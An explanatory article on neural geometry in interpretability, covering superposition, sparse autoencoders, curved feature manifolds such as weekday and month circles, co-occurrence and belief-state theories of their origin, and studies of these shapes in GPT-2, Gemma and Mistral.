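# Neural geometry in interpretability: feature manifolds and block-sparse featurizers

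## Background: activations, directions, sparse autoencoders and manifolds

Interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks compute internally and how. Neural geometry is an approach within this field that studies the shape a network's internal states trace out as some property of the input changes, such as the day of the week in a sentence or the angle of a curve in a picture. Its premise is that many properties occupy small curved shapes in the space of those states, whereas interpretability researchers have mostly looked for one direction per property. Block-sparse featurizers are tools for finding such shapes without a list of properties to look for.

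### Activations and single neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many image models split a picture into square patches. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token or patch. If a layer has d neurons, each activation has d numbers, and we can picture it as a point in a space with d axes, one per neuron. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, so we can't view these points directly.

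The simplest way to read such a point, one axis at a time, occasionally works but mostly fails in language models. It involves collecting the inputs that strongly activate a neuron and naming the neuron after what they share. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

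### One concept, one direction

If the axes are hard to read, slanted directions that mix many neurons may be easier. The linear representation hypothesis says that each concept is a direction in activation space and that the strength of the concept is the length along that direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote this as a sum. Give each feature a fixed direction a₁, a₂, … and let z₁, z₂, … be the strengths with which the features are present. The activation is then

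x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …

The best-known evidence that networks represent features as directions comes from word embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". A second argument is that directions are easy for a network to read. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplying by fixed weights and adding up the results, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in one step, while a feature stored in some other format would take more steps.

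*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims in the hypothesis. The first is that features add up to form an activation, as in the sum above. The second is that a linear probe, meaning a fixed weighted sum of the neurons, can recover each feature from the activation. The paper proves that the second requires more neurons, because features interfere with each other.

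### Superposition

A language model seems to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, which would be impossible if every feature needed a direction perpendicular to all the others. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use nearly perpendicular directions instead, which causes some interference between features. They call this superposition.

For example, a plane can represent three features using directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, the standard operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings, leaving the correct values for all three features. When two features are active at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature comes out at half strength. The scheme therefore works well only when features are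 rarely active together.

Elhage and colleagues found that the number of features a trained network stores depends on how often those features are on. They trained small networks to compress five synthetic features into two dimensions. When the features were on most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were mostly off, it stored more of them by letting their directions overlap. Garg and colleagues show that if at most k of m features are on at once, on the order of k² log m neurons are enough for linear probes to recover them all, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. With more elaborate decoding, the requirement drops to about k log(m/k). Both results are theoretical limits, and neither was measured in an actual model.

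Superposition would explain the cat-and-car neuron. With many more feature directions than axes, most directions cannot line up with an axis, so each neuron responds to many unrelated features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to undo the mixing by estimating both the directions and the strengths from the activations alone. It is a small network with two halves.

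The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix of weights, adds an offset and applies a ReLU. The result is the code: one coefficient for each of a large set of learned directions, the atoms, of which there are usually many more than there are neurons. Nearly all the coefficients should be zero for any one activation, which is what "sparse" means here. The decoder then multiplies each atom dᵢ, a direction of length 1, by its coefficient cᵢ and adds up the results, together with a constant vector b:

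x̂ = b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the encoder and the atoms to minimize ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(c₁ + c₂ + …), averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is a penalty for using atoms, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could rebuild every activation from hundreds of atoms, and the code would be no easier to read than the neurons. Many later SAEs replace the penalty with top-k selection, in which the encoder keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, so the experimenter chooses the number of active atoms directly.

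Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of the first kind on a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model, using 8 billion activations. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 atoms, and they studied one with 4,096 in detail. They wanted a single number to measure how well an SAE was working, as test loss does for an ordinary network, but found none that satisfied them, and this is still a problem. A low reconstruction loss shows that the atoms add up to roughly the right activation, but they may not be the pieces the network itself uses, since training ignores what the network does with the activation afterwards.

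An SAE also has the linear representation hypothesis built in. Each atom is one direction with its own coefficient, so no single atom can represent a concept that needs two coordinates.

### Seven days on a circle

The weekdays are such a concept. We can place them evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday on the right and the week running anticlockwise. Each day is 360/7 (about 51.4) degrees past the previous one, and its coordinates are the cosine and sine of its angle.

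| Day | Angle | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Suppose the day can be read along only one direction. The horizontal coordinate is the same for Tuesday and Sunday, for Wednesday and Saturday, and for Thursday and Friday. The vertical coordinate separates all seven days, but in the order Wednesday, Tuesday, Thursday, Monday, Friday, Sunday, Saturday. Slanted directions do not solve the problem, because the reading along any direction is the cosine of the angle between the day and that direction. The cosine falls over one half of the circle and rises over the other, so at most five successive days appear in order. Any cycle has this problem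 on a line. If the reading climbs steadily from Monday to Sunday, it has to drop all the way back on the next step, even though Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is.

The two coordinates together determine the angle, and dividing it by 51.4 degrees gives the number of days since Monday. Moving three days later means rotating by 154.3 degrees, whatever the starting day.

A single direction can still detect a day, even though it cannot capture the order of the week. Projecting onto the direction that points at Wednesday gives 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and less than zero for the other four days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Wednesday alone. A researcher could build seven such detectors, find that they all work, and conclude that each day has its own direction. But the detectors would work equally well if the network represented the days on one circle. Success with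 linear probes, which is much of the evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, therefore does not distinguish separate directions from a circle.

The circle is a simple example of a manifold. A manifold is a smooth shape, such as a curve or a curved surface, that looks flat when one zooms in far enough. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, and its span dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the whole shape. A circle has intrinsic dimension one, because the angle is enough to locate a point, and span dimension two, because it lies in a plane. The span dimension can be much larger than the intrinsic dimension. If each day is given two further coordinates, the cosine and sine of twice its angle, the days still lie on a closed curve of intrinsic dimension one, but the curve now spans four dimensions. Fel,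 Jacobs and colleagues (2026), who present block-sparse featurizers in *Structuring Sparsity*, assume that each concept has a low span dimension, and they note that this is a stronger assumption than a low intrinsic dimension.

A network might store the seven days of the week as separate points that happen to form a ring, rather than as points on a continuous curve. In a note on multidimensional features in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah suggests that it would count against this if a phrase like "midnight on Tuesday" had an activation between Tuesday's and Wednesday's. Points between the days that have intermediate meanings are evidence of a continuous shape.

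### Two meanings of "linear"

Whether the weekday circle refutes the linear representation hypothesis depends on what one counts as a feature, as Elhage and colleagues remarked. If its horizontal and vertical coordinates count as two features, the circle is consistent with the hypothesis, because every point on it is exactly a sum of the two. But neither feature means anything by itself, because neither matches a concept that people have a word for.

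In his note for Anthropic, Olah concedes that the 2022 definition combined two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that they are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that features present together add up and a feature grows stronger by scaling. If the days of the week lie on a circle centred on the origin, they don't form a one-dimensional feature, but the feature can still be linear, because each day is a ray from the origin and a stronger "Wednesday" lies further out along its ray. Olah thinks linearity matters much more. He writes that if it failed, a great many questions about how to interpret a network's weights would reopen, whereas most existing work could accommodate multidimensional features with little change. *Toy Models of Superposition* had promised an appendix on multidimensional features, but the team never published it.

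Most neural geometry work still treats an activation as a sum. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write it as a sum of a few terms, each a point on a manifold, with a single ray as a special case. The disagreement is therefore over whether one direction per concept is enough, which is a narrower question than the word "nonlinear" suggests.

### Looking at high-dimensional points

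Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a cloud of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the points along the first two or three of these directions gives a picture of a cloud that has thousands of dimensions. In plots of this kind, Bhalla and colleagues saw the weekdays arranged in a cycle inside the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

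Variance explained, written R², measures how much of the variation among the activations a reconstruction captures. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the total squared distance of the points from their average, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For the weekday circle, a reconstruction from any single direction has an R² of 0.5, and one from both coordinates has 1.

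PCA ranks directions by how much the points vary along them, but a network may rely on small variations. The Anthropic note warns against finding a clean shape in the first few components and dismissing the rest as noise, because the rest may be needed to get the distances between points right.

### From neuroscience to language models

Neuroscientists earlier made a similar change in their unit of analysis, from single cells, each tuned to one thing, to population codes, in which many cells with overlapping preferences jointly signal a value. When researchers plot this joint activity with one axis per cell, it often stays close to a surface of few dimensions, called a neural manifold. Fel and colleagues trace their method to this work and to models of vision. Olshausen and Field's 1996 sparse-coding algorithm, an ancestor of the SAE, recovered the edge-like receptive fields of the primary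 visual cortex from natural images alone. Independent subspace analysis, which Hyvärinen and Hoyer introduced in 2000, used a small subspace instead of a single direction as the unit, and reproduced the behaviour of cells that respond to an edge regardless of its phase, roughly its exact position.

Researchers have also studied manifolds in artificial networks. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024), the usual reference for language models, reported that representations of weekdays and months form circles. In vision models, researchers have described smooth surfaces on which colours vary by hue and lightness.

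### The neural geometry programme

Much of the work since then comes from Goodfire, whose series of posts on neural geometry opened in May 2026 with *The World Inside Neural Networks*. The post calls the subject "a crucial frontier in understanding, improving, and controlling models". It argues that computation turns representations into other representations, so nobody can fully explain a network's computation without explaining its representations, just as nobody could work out how a laptop sorts a list without knowing what bits are. It describes geometric structures as the data structures of neural networks and argues that knowing them should make it possible to explain a network's algorithms and, from those, its behaviour. Because SAEs, in the post's view, tend to break a manifold into pieces that look unrelated, it calls for new methods, both ones that start from a concept a person has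 chosen and ones that search without labels. It proposes using this work to extract scientific knowledge from models trained on scientific data and to design better and safer models.

Goodfire also sells interpretability tools. Its *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises Silico, a platform on which customers inspect and debug their own models with the company's techniques. In the Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, the price is given as $1,000 per seat per month for enterprise customers, and the company's staffed research engagements are said to cost up to seven figures. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced a $150 million funding round at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's commercial interest makes replication by people without one more valuable, though it doesn't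 make the company's measurements wrong.

The company's public post describes the evidence for curved structure in networks as "abundant and undeniable", but its researchers are more careful in their technical work. In a footnote, Bhalla and colleagues say that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope". In practice, they use it to mean a curved, low-dimensional structure on which activations appear to lie. The strict definition also requires every small neighbourhood of the shape to match a piece of flat space smoothly. They treat this as a working assumption, and call it an open problem whether real activations satisfy it or whether the name will last. A plot of seven weekday clusters in a ring cannot show whether activations meet the strict definition, because it has no points between the clusters.

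## Theory: why a network would represent a concept as a curve

A language model learns only from text, so if it represents the months as a circle, the circle has to come from regularities in the text, from the way training works, or from both. Several research groups, most of them outside Goodfire, have tried to derive such shapes mathematically. The most complete derivation starts from how often words appear near each other.

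### From word counts to coordinates

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, work with word-embedding models such as word2vec, which learn from a single statistic. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur close together, here within 16 words of each other. If two words had nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence measures the departure from that:

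Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

It is positive for words that keep company more often than chance and negative for words that avoid each other.

Training such a model roughly amounts to choosing a vector for each word so that the dot product of any two vectors is close to the two words' entry in the table M. These vectors are built from the eigenvectors of M, also called modes. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, and multiplying it by M only scales it by a factor called its eigenvalue. A word's coordinate for each mode is its number in that eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue. A model with d coordinates per word keeps the d modes with the largest eigenvalues.

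The central assumption is translation symmetry, which means the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them. January and March, for example, have the same entry as June and August. Shifting every month by one place therefore leaves the table unchanged. A cosine wave around the year, shifted by a month, is a mixture of the cosine and sine of the same frequency, so multiplying a wave by the table cannot change its frequency. The table's eigenvectors are therefore Fourier modes, the sines and cosines that complete a whole number of cycles per year. The cosine and sine of the same frequency have equal eigenvalues, and when they are also equal in size, they are the two coordinates of a circle.

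### Four seasons

A co-occurrence table for the names of the four seasons is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose its normalised entries are 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

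Every row sums to 2, so multiplying the table by the list (1, 1, 1, 1) doubles the list, and the eigenvalue is 2. The lists (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) come back unchanged, so both have eigenvalue 1. The list (1, −1, 1, −1) becomes all zeros, so its eigenvalue is 0.

To get coordinates, we scale each list to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The first mode gives every season the same coordinate, 0.71, which PCA removes when it subtracts the average. The alternating mode contributes nothing. The two modes with eigenvalue 1 put winter at (0.71, 0), spring at (0, 0.71), summer at (−0.71, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.71). The seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, although the table contains no angles. If we restore the constant coordinate, the dot products reproduce the table. For example, winter and spring give 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, and winter and summer give 0.5 −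 0.5 = 0.

Suppose instead that the four words name stages that don't wrap around, such as childhood, youth, middle age and old age. The first and last stages are no longer neighbours, so their 0.5 in the table becomes 0, and the other entries stay the same. After centring, the two largest modes place the stages on a horseshoe instead of a loop, at (0.69, 0.43), (0.43, −0.43), (−0.43, −0.43) and (−0.69, 0.43).

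### Circles, arcs and ripples

In Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the interval, for months and for historical years. That allowed them to calculate the whole curve. On a scale where the year has length 2, the coordinates that complete n cycles per year have amplitude

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence decays. Slow waves get the largest amplitudes, so a plot of the first two principal components is a circle. The next pair completes two cycles per year and bends the loop up and down twice, producing the saddle shape that the paper compares to a Pringle. For historical years, which have a beginning and an end, the waves don't fit a whole number of cycles and the result is an open, rippled curve.

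The formula also limits how close the curve can be to a flat circle. However slowly co-occurrence decays, the second frequency has at least half the amplitude of the first, the third has at least a third, and so on. With many evenly spaced values, a flat circle therefore accounts for at most about 61 percent of the variance. The curve's intrinsic dimension is one, but its span dimension is as large as the embedding allows. This is a difficulty for block-sparse featurizers, which rely on a low span dimension, although a few coordinates still capture most of the curve.

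*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives another reason for the extra bending. The next layer reads an activation through fixed weighted sums. If it uses only the value z, a simple arc is enough. If it also uses z², or a more complicated function of z, the curve must have a coordinate that varies in that way. A curve that winds through p + 2 dimensions lets the next layer read any polynomial in z up to degree p. On this account the ripples are useful, whereas in the Fourier derivation they appear whether or not anything reads them. Work on character counting adds another factor, a trade-off between using few dimensions and keeping nearby counts distinguishable.

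### Tests on embeddings and language models

For the main test, Karkada and colleagues built embeddings for the 25,000 most common words in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. They estimated σ from the month and year counts and compared the predicted curves with the embeddings. The frequencies and relative amplitudes matched, but the overall scale usually didn't. They attribute the mismatch to the derivation's assumption that M has no negative eigenvalues, since about half of M's eigenvalues are negative for real text.

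They then compared the same predictions with the activations of Google's language model Gemma 2 2B on prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The months again formed a loop and the years an open curve. For the 48 contiguous US states, they assumed that co-occurrence depends on the distance between two states' centres, and solved for the modes numerically because states are not evenly spaced. The largest predicted modes varied slowly across the map, as did the largest modes in the Wikipedia embeddings, in Gemma and in the text-embedding model EmbeddingGemma. These comparisons rest mostly on plots looking similar, and the proofs cover only word embeddings.

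Some of the mismatches can be traced to the text. The curve for historical years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has an unusual number of articles about them, which breaks the symmetry. "May" sits off the circle of months in the word embeddings because it is also a verb. In Gemma, it is off the circle when the prompt is the bare word, but when a sentence makes the meaning clear, the distortion fades from layer to layer, which a theory based on word counts doesn't explain.

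The derivation also explains why linear probes can easily read years and map coordinates. A probe that uses the first r coordinates can add r waves to approximate a straight line, and for a one-dimensional concept the probe's squared error shrinks roughly as 1/r. The Wikipedia embeddings followed this prediction.

### Deleting the month pairs

The circle might simply reflect how often one month appears near another. To check, Karkada and colleagues removed that information from the table of counts by setting Pᵢⱼ to PᵢPⱼ for every pair of months, which made the corresponding entries of M zero. Their abstract describes this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they edited only the table and did not retrain a language model on altered text.

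In embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order, with "May" left out of the PCA. The dot products between month vectors were also close to the original values of the deleted entries. Other words had supplied the missing information. For example, "ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. The seasonal eigenvalues grow with the number of words that vary with the season. If thousands of words do, deleting only 144 entries has little effect on the large modes, which low-dimensional embeddings keep. An embedding with as many dimensions as words would reproduce the zeros left by the deletion exactly, so recovering the circle depends on compression.

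A smaller version of the experiment supports this explanation. With the month pairs still deleted, ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not. The circle therefore reflects how words across the whole vocabulary relate to the time of year, more than direct associations between month names.

### When distance in the representation matches distance in the concept

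Points on a circle can be in the right order but unevenly spaced. Modell and colleagues ask when the spacing is meaningful. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two of them. The feature "date", for example, is the days of the year together with the number of days between each pair. They scale every representation to length 1 and make two assumptions.

The first assumption is that a concept's values and their representations correspond one to one and continuously. This alone preserves topology, so a cyclic concept becomes a closed loop and an interval becomes an open curve, though either may be distorted. The second assumption is that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of their representations (the dot product of the two unit vectors) falls as the squared distance between the values grows, by the same rule everywhere along the concept.

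The main theorem follows from adding up small distances along the curve. Two unit vectors with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart. If c is about 1 − κd² for values a small distance d apart, their representations are about √(2κ) × d apart. Any path along the curve is therefore √(2κ) times as long as the corresponding path through the concept, so the shortest paths correspond too.

The theorem covers distances along the curve, not straight-line distances. On the weekday circle, Wednesday is 1.80 from Monday along the arc and Thursday is 2.69, which is the correct ratio of two days to three. The straight-line distances are 1.56 and 1.95, which makes Thursday look too close.

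Modell and colleagues tested the idea on years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, using an SAE to isolate the part of the activation that concerns years. They estimated distances along the curve by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and finding the shortest route through the links. The order of the years was almost perfect, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years lay farther apart than even spacing would predict. When they replaced each year with the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, the distances between years on this new scale had a correlation of 0.99 with the distances along the curve. On that scale the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times the step from 1900 to 1901.

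The logarithmic scale is plausible, but it was chosen after a linear one had failed and was tested on the same points. If it is right, a model released later should have the stretched region in a different place, and checking this would be a fairer test. The stretching also counts against exact translation symmetry, under which a year's place in history makes no difference.

For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, the correlation with the obvious circular distance was 0.97. The evidence for colours was weaker. Both results required first projecting the embeddings onto a few principal components, and the discarded components also had visible structure.

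Projection may be necessary for a mathematical reason. If cosine similarity decays exponentially with the interval d, as the Wikipedia counts suggest, then for small intervals it falls in proportion to d rather than d². The distance between representations then grows as √d, and the curve's measured length keeps increasing as the steps get finer, so the theorem fails. Keeping only the slow waves makes the curve smooth again. The two theories are therefore compatible for the first few coordinates but not for the full exponential curve.

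Ordinary distance may also be the wrong measure. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), which maps how language models encode their predictions about sequences of numbers, cites a proposal to measure the distance between two activations by how much the resulting output probabilities differ.

### Features that are functions

So far each input has had one value, such as a month or a year. A network may instead need to represent a whole function, such as how likely each day of the week is. Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, use the term "feature field" for a function defined over a manifold or similar space. Their examples include belief distributions and value functions, which give the worth of each possible situation.

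A linear field probe gives a function over the underlying space, rather than the single number an ordinary linear probe gives. It has a vector for each point in the space, and the dot product of that vector with the activation is the function's value at that point. The probe vectors trace a shape in activation space, and Yocum and colleagues prove that the geometry of this shape determines which functions the network can represent linearly. They also report evidence of feature fields in transformers.

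For weekdays, the theorem implies that if the probe vectors lie on a plain circle, every readable function is a single cosine wave with one peak. Suppose the network represents uncertainty between Tuesday and Saturday by adding their vectors. The sum points halfway between Sunday and Monday, neither of which is a candidate. If each day's vector also includes the cosine and sine of twice its angle, the same sum gives its two highest readings at Tuesday and Saturday. These extra terms appear as ripples in the circle, and they let the network represent both candidates at once.

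### Belief states: a shape predicted before training

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) also study how networks represent uncertainty, but they derive the shape from the process that generates the data. They use hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An observer who knows the model but sees only the tokens can calculate the probability of each hidden state. These probabilities form the belief state, which the observer updates with Bayes' rule after every token.

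One of their example processes emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, one for each position in the cycle. Before the observer sees any tokens, each state has probability 1/3. If the first token is a 0, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 0 as a random digit. The next token is therefore the fixed 1 with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If a 1 follows, the observer knows that the random digit comes next. The chance of a 0 next is 1/2 both at the start and after "01", but the belief states differ, and so do the predictions for later tokens.

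If a hidden Markov model has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle. The possible belief states form a shape that depends only on the model, so researchers can calculate it before training a network. For a process called Mess3, the shape is a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3 sequences, then used linear regression to look for a plane in its 64-dimensional activation space where the activations reproduced the belief states. They found the fractal there, and it sharpened gradually during training.

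Two controls make it unlikely that the regression itself created the shape, which is possible in principle because it is fitted to the target position of each point. The fit held for the 80 percent of inputs left out of the regression, and when the team shuffled the belief states among the inputs, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

In a second process, many belief states give the same next-token probabilities. The distances between activations matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) far better than they matched the distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). This is evidence that the network keeps information about tokens beyond the next one. However, the shape appeared only when the team concatenated the activations of all the layers.

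Accurate prediction does not require this geometry. Shai and colleagues report that someone built a transformer by hand that solves the second task perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. The architecture also affects the geometry. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes a different fractal in the middle of networks trained on Mess3. It arises because attention, the step that brings in information from earlier tokens, adds up their contributions with weights that shrink with distance, while Bayes' rule combines them differently.

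### Follow-ups in 2026

A belief state over everything a text might be about would need an impossible number of dimensions. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether networks avoid this by tracking independent parts of the problem separately. They ran five independent processes at once and merged their outputs into a single token, so nothing in the data marked the five parts. Tracking every combination takes 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes two per process, or 10 in total. During training, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95 percent of the variance in the activations fell to about 10, compared with 135 for a representation of every combination. Early in training, the networks favoured separate tracking even when the processes were linked and tracking them separately made prediction worse.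 This is the best theoretical support for treating an activation as a sum of points from several manifolds, although it comes from small networks and artificial data.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open language models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters 20,000-token sequences of the letters F, Q and V. The sequences came from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. Late in the sequences, linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. These scores somewhat overstate the support for the theory, because activations from sequences with little or no memory also scored surprisingly high in three of the four families. The margin over those low-memory sequences is better evidence, and it rose and fell with the margin the theory predicted.

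Balcells and colleagues also changed the activations for the last ten tokens to encode a different belief state. The models' predictions moved towards those the new belief state implied, and inserting a random belief state had no such effect. But a belief state contains the next-token probabilities, so the intervention may have worked through those alone. No one yet knows whether the other information in the belief state affects later predictions.

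Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody knows its hidden states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts among the SAE atoms of a pretrained language model. Atoms that each cover a different part of one variable can falsely appear to form such a shape. Only one candidate passed both a prediction test and an intervention test.

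Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided the problem by adding a hidden variable of his own. He had a language model write ordinary text while he nudged its activations along one of eight unrelated SAE atoms. After each token the active atom usually stayed the same, but sometimes it switched to one of its two neighbours on a ring. He then trained a 110-million-parameter model from scratch on the text. A linear probe recovered the belief state with an R² of 0.49, compared with 0.41 for a control model trained on text in which the atom could switch to any of the other seven.

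The two models differed more clearly in how they arranged the eight states. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, using only tokens before the first switch so that traces of the previous state could not create a ring. A circle in the true order explained 38 percent of the variation among the averages, more than a circle in any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the control model, the true order was unremarkable. The ring is weak, though, because the average across all orders is already 29 percent. Eight centred points can vary in seven independent ways and a circle uses two, which gives an average of 2/7. The experiment also doesn't favour belief states over word counts as the cause, because the circular order of the states makes neighbouring states occur close together in the text.

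### What could refute these theories, and what they leave out

The word-count theory would be hard to defend if a network arranged values on a circle even though their co-occurrence with each other and with the rest of the vocabulary had no cyclic pattern. It would also fail if changing the pattern didn't change the shape. Jerpelea proposes testing the theory directly by taking values that already resemble each other, such as colours, introducing a sequence that contradicts their resemblance, and seeing which arrangement the model learns. The belief-state theory is easier to refute than the word-count theory in artificial settings, where it predicts the position of every point, but nobody can yet calculate the shape it predicts for natural language.

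None of the theories covers every kind of concept. Karkada and colleagues say theirs does not explain hierarchies, such as animal, dog and terrier. Modell and colleagues need a person to propose the distance before they can test it, and proposing one is hard for a concept like emotion.

The larger omission is that the theory doesn't establish whether a network uses the curve. A word-embedding model has no later layers that could read a month's angle or rotate January into April. It still produces the circle, because the circle summarizes the counts efficiently. A language model could learn the same circle from the same statistics and add months by some unrelated method. Shai and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their work on fractals. They found the belief states but did not test whether the network contains a circuit that updates them.

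## Observation: curved structure in the activations of known concepts

The most direct way to look for a manifold is to choose a concept, collect the activations for its values and examine the shape they form. Researchers have found circles, arcs and curved surfaces this way since 2024. They disagree about what the shapes prove, partly because data with no curved features can produce similar plots.

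### When a feature is irreducible

Two coordinates that trace a circle might be two ordinary features plotted against each other. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues give a definition meant to tell the difference. They treat a feature as a function that gives each input in some set a point with one or more coordinates. The feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift of the axes, its coordinates split into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

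- The feature is separable, meaning that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), so knowing a gives no information about b.
- The feature is a mixture, meaning that the inputs fall into two groups and b is fixed at zero throughout one of them.

A feature is irreducible if it is neither separable nor a mixture. The latitude and longitude of a place are an example of a separable feature, and the breed of a dog is an example of a mixture if each breed has its own direction.

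The four seasons from the previous section are reducible, even though they lie on a circle in calendar order. Rotating their coordinates by 45 degrees puts winter at (0.5, 0.5), spring at (−0.5, 0.5), summer at (−0.5, −0.5) and autumn at (0.5, −0.5). If the seasons are equally common, the two rotated coordinates are independent. The first separates autumn and winter from spring and summer, and the second separates winter and spring from summer and autumn. Seven weekdays on a circle can't be split this way because no rotation arranges them in a grid.

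Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replace the two conditions with scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, where mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a thin band around a line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index. If a network gave each weekday its own perpendicular direction, the other six days would all be at zero along Wednesday's direction, so the mixture index would be 6/7. On the weekday circle, a thin band can hold at most two of the seven days, so the index is 2/7.

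### Circles in GPT-2 and Mistral

To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE atoms that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and applied PCA to the result. In GPT-2 small, they found separate groups that arranged the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in circles. In Mistral 7B, a larger model, they found circles for the days and the months.

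They then ranked 1,000 GPT-2 groups by multiplying the separability index by one minus the mixture index. The days came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. Combining the two scores differently moved the months down to 105th. The known circles therefore rank high, but so do many groups that nobody has been able to interpret. Engels and colleagues say it is unclear why they did not find more interpretable groups. In a comment on the LessWrong post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a researcher describes looking at about 2,000 groups from Mistral 7B, of which only the days and the months seemed clearly interesting.

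The order of the days is good evidence that the circles did not arise by chance. Seven points can be arranged around a circle in 360 orders, ignoring direction, so seven unrelated vectors would appear in calendar order in about 1 in 360 plots. The published plots show whichever components made the circle clearest, usually the second and third, and choosing the best of four planes raises the chance to about 1 in 90. Twelve months have almost 20 million possible orders, so they are much less likely to appear in calendar order by chance.

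### Moving a day around the circle

Engels and colleagues also tested whether the circles affect what a model does. They used 49 prompts about weekdays, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, close to the 7 and 12 expected from guessing, so a model can have the circle without being able to do the arithmetic.

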